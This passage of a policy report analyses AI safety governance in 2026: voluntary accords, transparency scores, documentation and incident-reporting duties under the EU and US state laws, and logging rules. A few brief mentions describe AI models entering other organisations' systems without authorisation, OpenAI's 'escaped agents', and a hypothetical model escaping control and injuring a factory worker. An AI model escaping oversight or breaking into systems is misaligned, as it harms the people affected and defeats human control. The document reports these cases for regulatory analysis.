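The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to the terms while they remain secret. They may also question how independent the government's testers are, because staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to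 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a more ambitious document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor also assesses them, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports.

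The accord had no dates until early December. Each company has now agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor would check.

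Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, though it could lead to firmer rules. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the official in charge may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

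### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently gives independent evaluators no access could therefore sign without changing its practices. Another clause commits all signatories to strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation, but this adds little in countries whose authorities have set none.

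Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris declaration but are not party to the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both.

Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl listed nine governments and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The omission may be a clerical error, but if Sakana withdrew, the declaration did not require it to explain why.

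| Instrument | Documentation | Logs | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public report on each significant new model | None | Red-teaming by outsiders |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety framework | None | Company explains outsiders' role, if any |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Risk decisions throughout a system's life | Monitoring in use, no set log | Independent assessors or uninvolved staff |
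| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Technical documentation and management records | Event logs, at least while in use | Accredited certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Enough for an assessor to review or repeat tests | None | When the developer thinks it appropriate |
| US voluntary review, June 2026 | None in the order | None | Government access for up to 30 days |
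| White House accord, September 2026 | Roadmap for technical controls | None | External auditor |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

### Scores against the pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores are a better measure of what outsiders can confirm than of how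 secure the companies are.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices already present in the twelve would have scored 52%, which makes the low scores harder to attribute to judging a young field by the standards of industries such as nuclear power or aviation. Most of the companies had also set no quantitative limit on the risk they would accept, which makes it hard to say when the Seoul promise to stop would apply.

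### The fall in transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, scores how much large developers disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training computation and what happens after a model is in use. Stanford (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, averaging roughly 75, 35 and 15. IBM had the highest score.

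Part of the fall comes from changes in the index itself, which in 2025 had new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Participation also fell. In 2024 all 14 companies prepared reports on their own models, and each disclosed new information on 16 indicators on average, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). In 2025 only seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

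A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Each of the index's 100 indicators is worth about a point. If staying out cost each of the six companies 16 points, the average would drop by

6/13 × 16 ≈ 7 points,

or about two-fifths of the 18-point fall. The true effect could be smaller, since not every new disclosure earned a point. Meta's score is harder to explain in this way. It fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, although Meta submitted its own report in both years.

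Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies that sell to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. This suggests some commercial pressure, since business customers may be asking for documents and getting them. Four companies are too few to confirm this, and small customers lack the leverage to make such requests effective.

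### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. The pledges left companies to interpret terms such as "experimental" and "frontier", so neither case was a clear breach.

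xAI has less of an excuse. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and delivered it in August. In July it had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. That also appeared in August, some six weeks after customers had begun using the model.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents, possibly without any legal duty to do so. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. These disclosures were useful even though they hurt the companies, but outsiders cannot know which incidents the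 companies did not disclose.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company from September 2023 to pause training more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while competitors continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that existing tests were often too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead, and distinguishes what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

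The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause required little sacrifice while its models were far from the thresholds, but would have required a large one by 2026. OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Under such a condition, a company's safeguards can depend on its least careful competitor. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, a pause commitment is credible only when it binds every leading developer.

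### The case for voluntary rules

The best argument for leaving these matters to companies is that voluntary commitments can take effect sooner than laws. The signatories of the White House accord gave themselves 93 days from the ceremony to hire an external auditor. In Illinois, the audit duty starts almost 18 months after the governor's signature. This comparison somewhat overstates the accord's speed, because hiring an auditor is only the first step of an audit.

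Defenders of voluntary rules also say that nobody yet knows enough to write good compulsory ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous outside assessments and that the methods are still changing. The business group BSA told MLex that California was setting up an auditing regime while AI standards were still being developed. Independent experts agree that assessment is difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. A legislature that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would probably regret it now.

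This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a weaker one for letting companies publish nothing. A law can require a report and an audit while leaving the methods to specialists, as the American state laws roughly do.

Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, defended the accord to Rugaber and colleagues as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Developers need room to try different methods, but others can learn from those trials only if they see the results. The federal framework is unpublished and developers' contracts with their testers are private, so outsiders have little to study. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. He expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve.

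Some developers do not want to rely on voluntary rules. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has written that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Such a rule would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for assessments.

### What legal force changes

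Under a statute, companies no longer choose which subjects to cover or when to report. California requires a frontier developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys a new model, so a delay like xAI's in 2025 could now lead to a penalty. But giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law, and a company in Google's position might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation.

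Even if the fine is small, an enforceable duty gives the Attorney General a reason to investigate and lets a court decide what a disputed term means. Under the 2023 and 2024 pledges, OpenAI could decide for itself whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

Legal requirements make it harder for companies to withdraw from safety commitments, although less so than one might expect. California's law did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its pause commitment within two months of the law taking effect. A large developer in California may rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it must keep a framework. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an auditor. Legislators can weaken these duties too, as New York's did when they removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act, but they have to change a public text to do so,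 and the change applies to every competitor at once.

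## Safety documentation: what must be written down and kept

AI companies may have to write four kinds of safety documents. A safety framework covers the whole company, a model report covers one model, a technical file covers one system, and an incident report covers one event. The large developer in the hiring example might have to write all four. The 40-person vendor doesn't train models, so it needs only a technical file and, if a serious incident occurs, an incident report.

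### The company's safety framework

California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in its framework, and New York and Illinois copied the list. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, the use of national and international standards, the risks of using models internally, internal governance, and how the developer updates the framework.

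California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, whereas the final text from the New York State Senate requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. A sentence such as "we follow industry practice in securing model weights" might be enough in California but would be hard to defend in New York.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* places further requirements on developers that sign it. A developer's framework must divide risks into tiers, justify the criteria for accepting risks, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution and stating its assumptions. A regulator can later compare this forecast with events. If a company expects to reach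 the next tier in 2029 but gets there in 2027, it has probably scheduled its safeguards too late.

At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether its framework is still adequate and list any occasions when it did not follow the framework, with the reasons. The American laws also require a yearly review of the framework, but only Illinois requires a record of departures from it, which the outside auditor must write.

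### The report on each model

The American laws require very little from a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. It must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Most of this would be on the product page anyway, and none of the seven fields requires the developer to mention any tests, even for a dangerous model.

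A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires these summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. A company that adjusts its model every few weeks can therefore largely choose which adjustments to report. The vendor of the hiring agent may learn of unreported ones only when the agent's scores shift.

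Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California a developer may set a different schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to the new schedule.

#### The EU model report

The model report in the EU Code is much more detailed. Measures 7.1 to 7.7 set out its contents and timing:

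| Measure | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | Capabilities and tendencies, training method, expected uses, versions on sale, and how the model should behave, including its system prompt |
| 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how the company decided to proceed |
| 7.3 | All test results relevant to systemic risk, how the tests worked, sample outputs, safeguards and their limits, security measures, and plans for the next six months |
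| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risk, such as a new training technique or model reasoning that people find harder to follow |
| 7.6 | Updates, with a version number and an explanation of the changes |
| 7.7 | Access for the AI Office to the whole report by the release date |

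Measure 7.2 requires a developer to record in the report any condition it relies on to justify accepting a risk. For example, a developer might accept a certain hacking risk because its model cannot run programs. If it later decides to give the model that ability, the justification fails, and the developer must reassess the risk and finish updating the report before it releases the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as no riskier than a model already judged safe.

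Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that outsiders can interpret the results for themselves. Five is enough to reveal a gross fault. Suppose that in 30% of attempts the model failed only because a tool it needed had crashed, so that its score understates what it can do. The chance that at least one of the five samples shows a crash is

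1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

If crashes spoiled only 5% of attempts, the chance of finding at least one spoiled attempt in five samples would fall to 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23, and a reader would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. The AI Office may request more samples, but someone there must first recognize the need.

### The technical file on each system

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a technical file before putting the system on the market, and to keep the file up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file is for national authorities and notified bodies, though small firms may provide a simplified version. A vendor of hiring tools, for example, assesses its own product, so an authority may be the first outsider to read the file.

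The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. The CV-screening vendor would have to describe the agent's purpose and version, how the agent uses the supplier's model and arrives at a score, and what the vendor assumed about the applicants. It would also have to explain why it chose its accuracy measures, how accurate the agent is for particular groups, how a recruiter can oversee the agent, and what has changed since the first version. The rest of the file covers risk management, cybersecurity, technical standards, the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring the agent after sale.

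The responsible staff must date and sign every test report, which makes it riskier for a vendor to invent a test after someone complains. Annex IV does not expressly require a margin of error, though, and without one a test result can mislead. Suppose the vendor tested the agent on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it passed 300 of the men and 279 of the women. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.93. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

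√(1/279 − 1/1000 + 1/300 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.070,

so an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from exp(ln 0.93 − 1.96 × 0.070) ≈ 0.81 to exp(ln 0.93 + 1.96 × 0.070) ≈ 1.07. That is just clear of the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. If the vendor had tested only 200 men and 200 women, and 60 and 56 had passed, the ratio would still be 0.93, but the interval would run from 0.69 to 1.27. A file that contains only the figure 0.93 does not tell an inspector which of these tests the vendor ran.

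Annex IV also covers changes the provider has planned in advance and how it will stay compliant afterwards. Since suppliers often retire their models, a sensible vendor could use this part of the file to explain how it will test a replacement.

Providers must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), each member state decides what happens to the file if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then, which could well happen to a firm of 40 people.

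### What the supplier tells firms that build on its model

The vendor cannot complete its file without information from its model supplier. Under Annex XI of the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*), developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the authorities may request. Annex XII (ai-act-law.eu, *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*) lists what developers must give firms that build on the model, such as its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and how it interacts with other software.

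The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU Code, combines the two lists and marks who may receive each item. Developers should give downstream firms their part without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its part, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. These are some of the fields:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
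|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to integrate the model | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the developer cleaned and filtered its data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |

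The last row is a problem for a company that sells hiring software, because the company does not automatically receive the information on bias, or any test results, which have no field on the form. The vendor can ask for more. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a supplier that has signed the code must normally answer within 14 days if the vendor needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The vendor has a good argument that it does, because its own file must cover discriminatory effects. The supplier may still reply that the details are a trade secret, and a small vendor can then do little except complain to the authorities or look for another supplier.

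If the vendor moved to a freely downloadable model, it could run any tests it liked on its own copy, but it might not get the developer's account of how the model was made. This is because these documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

The form would also let the AI Office check whether a model falls below a computing threshold. The Office can obtain the number of parameters (*N*) and the amount of training data (*D*) and estimate the training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*. But the form has a field only for total parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time, the estimate would be ten times too high, so the Office would have to request the smaller number as well.

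### Incident reports

The deadline for an incident report depends on the law, the type of harm, and the event that starts the clock:

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |
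| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the danger |
| EU Code, models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident |

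Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a factory's computers, and a machine injures a worker. The factory shuts the machine down, so there is no continuing danger. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March 2027, the developer's engineers have good reason to think their model was responsible, but the company doesn't formally conclude this until 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March. The developer must report to Illinois by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. New York's deadline is the same if the clock starts with reasonable belief, but the statute joins its two starting points with "or", so a company might argue that the clock starts with its formal conclusion and that it has until Thursday 11 March. Under the EU Code, the report is due on 8 March. In California, the developer has until 18 March even if "discovery" happened on 3 March.

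The EU Code also covers more events. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, even when no one is hurt. The American definitions leave out many such breaches, as the dispute over OpenAI's escaped agents showed.

The three American states require a report to include only the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A signatory's first report under the EU Code must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the developer records any facts that are missing at first. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis with the inputs and outputs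 that led to the harm. The Safety and Security Chapter warns that such information is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating an incident with a high-risk system must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The CV-screening vendor, for example, could not rewrite the agent's instructions without telling the authorities and then test whether the original instructions had been at fault.

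Under the draft guidance described in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can qualify even without physical harm. It is less clear when the reporting period would start. A ratio of 0.72 between women's and men's pass rates is a warning sign, but a vendor could reasonably want to investigate before accepting that a breach had occurred. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, if the employer is the first to identify a serious incident and the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's duties as provider.

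Customers and the public will learn little from the American reports. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an entry concerns, so officials may be reluctant to include much detail.

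### Readers, retention and redaction

| Document | Readers | Updates | Retention | Permitted omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, US states | Public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Redacted passages for 5 years | Trade secrets; cybersecurity, public safety and national security details |
| Model report, US states | Public | New or substantially modified model | Redacted passages for 5 years | The same |
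| Framework and model report, EU Code | AI Office; public summary if needed | When circumstances change, plus regular reviews | Supporting technical records for 10 years | From the AI Office's copy of the model report, only what national security law requires |
| Model documentation, EU Code | AI Office and national authorities on request; partly downstream firms | Relevant changes | 10 years, including old versions | Trade secrets, in extra information for downstream firms |
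| Technical file, EU | Authorities and notified bodies | Kept up to date | 10 years | Article 11 provides for none |
| Incident report, US states | State officials | Amended report, if the developer wishes | No set period | No express rule |
| Incident report, EU Code | AI Office and national authorities | Every four weeks until resolved | 5 years | What other EU law requires |

The EU's regulator can read far more than its counterparts in the three states, but the European public may be entitled to less than Californians are. Signatories of the Code must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas large developers in California must publish both documents. A developer that sells in both places will probably publish the same documents everywhere.

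The American state laws require a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why. This works well enough when the reason is specific. For example, the questions in a test of bioweapons knowledge could help a criminal, but the model's score usually could not, so a developer should be able to remove the questions and leave the score. "Trade secrets" is a broader reason and harder for outsiders to challenge. California and New York have no routine procedure for checking whether a redaction was necessary. Starting in 2028, the auditor in Illinois will be able to see the unredacted text.

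The state laws require developers to keep redacted material for five years, but do not expressly require them to keep superseded frameworks online. Researchers who want to know whether a company has weakened its promises would be wise to save their own copies.

### A useful entry

Most of these rules specify which subjects a company must cover, but a company can cover a subject without giving the reader any information. For example, it could write in a model report, "We tested the model extensively for misuse and found no unacceptable risk." That sentence gives no version, test, result or limit, and the company could use it for any model it makes.

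Here is an invented entry on the same subject:

> On 4 May we gave version 4.2, with its safety filters off, 120 tasks that each required it to break into a test server. It succeeded at 18 of them (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 21%). Our limit for release without filters is 20%. Because the interval includes 20%, we treated the limit as reached. The head of safety approved release on 12 May on condition that the filters stay on. We will repeat the test before giving the model any new tools.

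An examiner could rerun the tasks on version 4.2, recount the successes, check that customers' copies have the filters on, and ask the head of safety about the decision. The uncertainty makes a practical difference here. The interval is approximately

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.064.

With 1,200 tasks and the same success rate, the result would have been 0.15 ± 0.020, and the company could have concluded that the model was below its limit. Someone who reads only "15%, below our limit of 20%" would not know that the smaller test had too few tasks to support that conclusion.

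The longer entry could still be wrong, but it gives critics a specific number to dispute. They might argue that the tasks are much easier than breaking into a real company, or that 20% is a reckless limit.

### The paperwork objection

Some critics doubt that disclosure laws make companies safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment with them, and asks whether a disclosure-based law is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The scores depend heavily on the choice of principles, but the question is fair. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The pessimistic view is that companies will hire people to write the documents and will publish them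 on time, but won't change how they build their models.

The American laws may encourage vague writing. They forbid a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A specific claim such as "it succeeded at 18 of 120 tasks" is easier to prove false than "we test extensively", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague one. Nothing in California's list of topics clearly rules it out.

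The best reply is that documents give other people something to verify. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on these grounds. Under the law, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials can then check their claims. The writers know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it. One has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has gone to Anthropic. The writers acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

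This reply hardly applies to the basic American model report, whose seven fields contain almost nothing worth verifying. It applies better to the EU Code, which gives an examiner much more to check because a signatory must hand over all relevant test results and explain how it scored them. Outsiders can also turn such requirements into criteria for assessing documents. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* does this for the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. One criterion is whether the document includes all the significant behaviours that the developer intends.

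So the paperwork objection is largely an argument for better fields and for examiners who will use them. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether its documents will improve. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. Requiring companies to record the version, method, result, margin of error and decision for each important test would make the documents much less vague. A company that has run the test properly should already have this information.

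### A minimum set for the CV-screening firm and its supplier

A workable minimum for the hiring example would consist of seven documents, most of which one law or another already requires in some form:

| Writer | Document | Minimum contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Safety framework | Risk limits, safeguards at each limit, who decides, past departures | Public, with redactions; regulator in full |
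| Model supplier | Model report | Version, tests, results with margins of error, reasons for release, conditions that would end the justification | Public, with redactions; regulator in full |
| Model supplier | Customer documentation | Intended uses, known limitations, bias tests, notice of every change to the model | Vendor |
| Model supplier | Incident report | Dates, harm, versions affected, cause, response | Regulator; a short notice to affected vendors |
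| Vendor | Technical file | Agent and model versions, instructions, scoring method, tests by group, recommended cut-off, plan for retesting | Authorities and auditors |
| Vendor | Instructions for the employer | What the score means, tested settings, accuracy by group, when a recruiter should overrule it | Employer |
| Vendor | Incident report | Dates, applicants affected, settings in use, cause, response | Authorities and employer |

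The vendor does not now routinely receive two of the supplier's items, which are the results of bias tests on the model and notice of every change, including those the supplier considers minor. The test results could help the vendor decide where to look first for bias in its own agent, though they would not show whether that agent is fair. Notice of minor changes matters because a supplier may not know that a small adjustment to how its model summarises text will lower the scores of applicants with career breaks. The vendor can find this out by rerunning its tests, provided it knows that something has changed.

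Both firms should also keep old versions of their documents. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant in March 2028, and the applicant complains to an authority a year later. The authority will need the technical file as it stood in March 2028, including the tests and the recommended cut-off. The EU Code requires model suppliers to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years. Article 18 also requires the vendor to keep its technical file for ten years but does not expressly mention earlier versions, so a vendor that overwrites the file with each update might believe it is complying.

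## Logging: what a system must record about its own operation

The vendor's technical file describes how the hiring agent performed on test applications, but not how it handled a particular person's CV. An authority can find that out only if the agent logged its actions at the time and somebody kept the log. EU law requires both, but the minimum retention period is six months, so the log may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains.

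### Article 12 of the AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the logging duty for high-risk systems in three paragraphs. Under the first, a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. This is a design requirement that falls on the provider, so a vendor could not meet it by asking recruiters to note the agent's scores in a spreadsheet.

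The second paragraph sets out three purposes for the logs. First, they must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. For the hiring agent, a sudden fall in women's scores or a new underlying model would be relevant. Second, the logs must help the provider monitor its product after sale, which might include comparing the agent's error rate in June with the rate in January. Third, they must let the deployer monitor the system in operation. An employer could then notice, for example, that its staff are using the agent for a kind of job it was never tested on.

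The third paragraph contains the only list of specific items, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually from camera images. Such a system must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended;
- the reference database against which it checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

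The third item covers only searches that produced a match. An auditor could use the log to count how often the system matched the wrong person, but the log need not contain the images in which the system failed to recognise someone.

Article 12 does not expressly require a hiring agent's logs to include any of the four items. Read literally, it does not even require the vendor to record the time of a rejection, although a log without times probably could not serve the three purposes.

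### How long companies must keep logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor will hold most of the logs, and the employer may have little more than a list of scores. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* adds that a longer period applies where another law sets one.

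The vendor must keep its technical file, which describes how the agent was supposed to work, for ten years, but the record of what the agent did might be kept for only six months. An authority could argue that six months is too short for hiring, because applicants often learn late, or never, that software rejected them. The Act's reference to the system's purpose supports that argument but does not settle it.

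Storage is a weak reason for deleting logs early. A company that logs a million events a day, at 2 kilobytes (KB) each, produces 2 gigabytes (GB) a day. Over 183 days that comes to

1,000,000 × 2 KB × 183 = 366 GB,

which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The 40-person vendor would need far less. If 200 employers each received 650 applications a year and the agent logged 20 events for each application, the vendor would store

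200 × 650 × 20 × 2 KB = 5.2 GB a year,

or 52 GB over ten years. The estimate does depend on the size of the events. Two kilobytes hold about 300 words, enough for a score, some version numbers and a reference to the CV, but not for the CV itself or everything the model wrote. If full transcripts were a hundred times larger, the first company would need 36.6 terabytes. That is still manageable for a business of that size. Privacy is a better argument for early deletion, since the logs describe people who may never have had any other dealings with the vendor.

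Under China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a provider that supplies content without the visible label at a user's request must keep logs about who received it for at least six months. The same minimum applies to network logs. Both requirements help officials trace who used a service, but they would not help anyone work out why a hiring agent gave an applicant 64 points instead of 74.

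### What the law leaves open

aai-institute points out that the AI Act does not specify what data an ordinary high-risk system should record. It recommends that a provider work from its risk assessment: describe the system's purpose, identify situations that could lead to harm, decide how to recognise each one, and choose the events to log. For example, a vendor of CV-screening software might identify the risk that a new version of its supplier's model will give lower scores to applicants with career breaks. It could detect this by comparing the scores of applicants with and without breaks before and after each update. For every application, it would then have to log the model version, the score and whether the CV contained a break. A vendor that had not thought of the risk would probably not log career breaks, and could not easily recover that information once the CVs were gone.

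Providers will therefore reach different answers. *Decision Trace Schema* calls the translation of the law into engineering specifications "ad hoc", with each system's architect deriving a design from the legal text. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps automatically, checks for missing events, logs kept for less than six months, manual or sampled logging, and logs that cannot be linked to a system version. It also requires a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 does not list them for most high-risk systems. A provider that left out the operator identifier would fail the framework's check but might still comply with the law.

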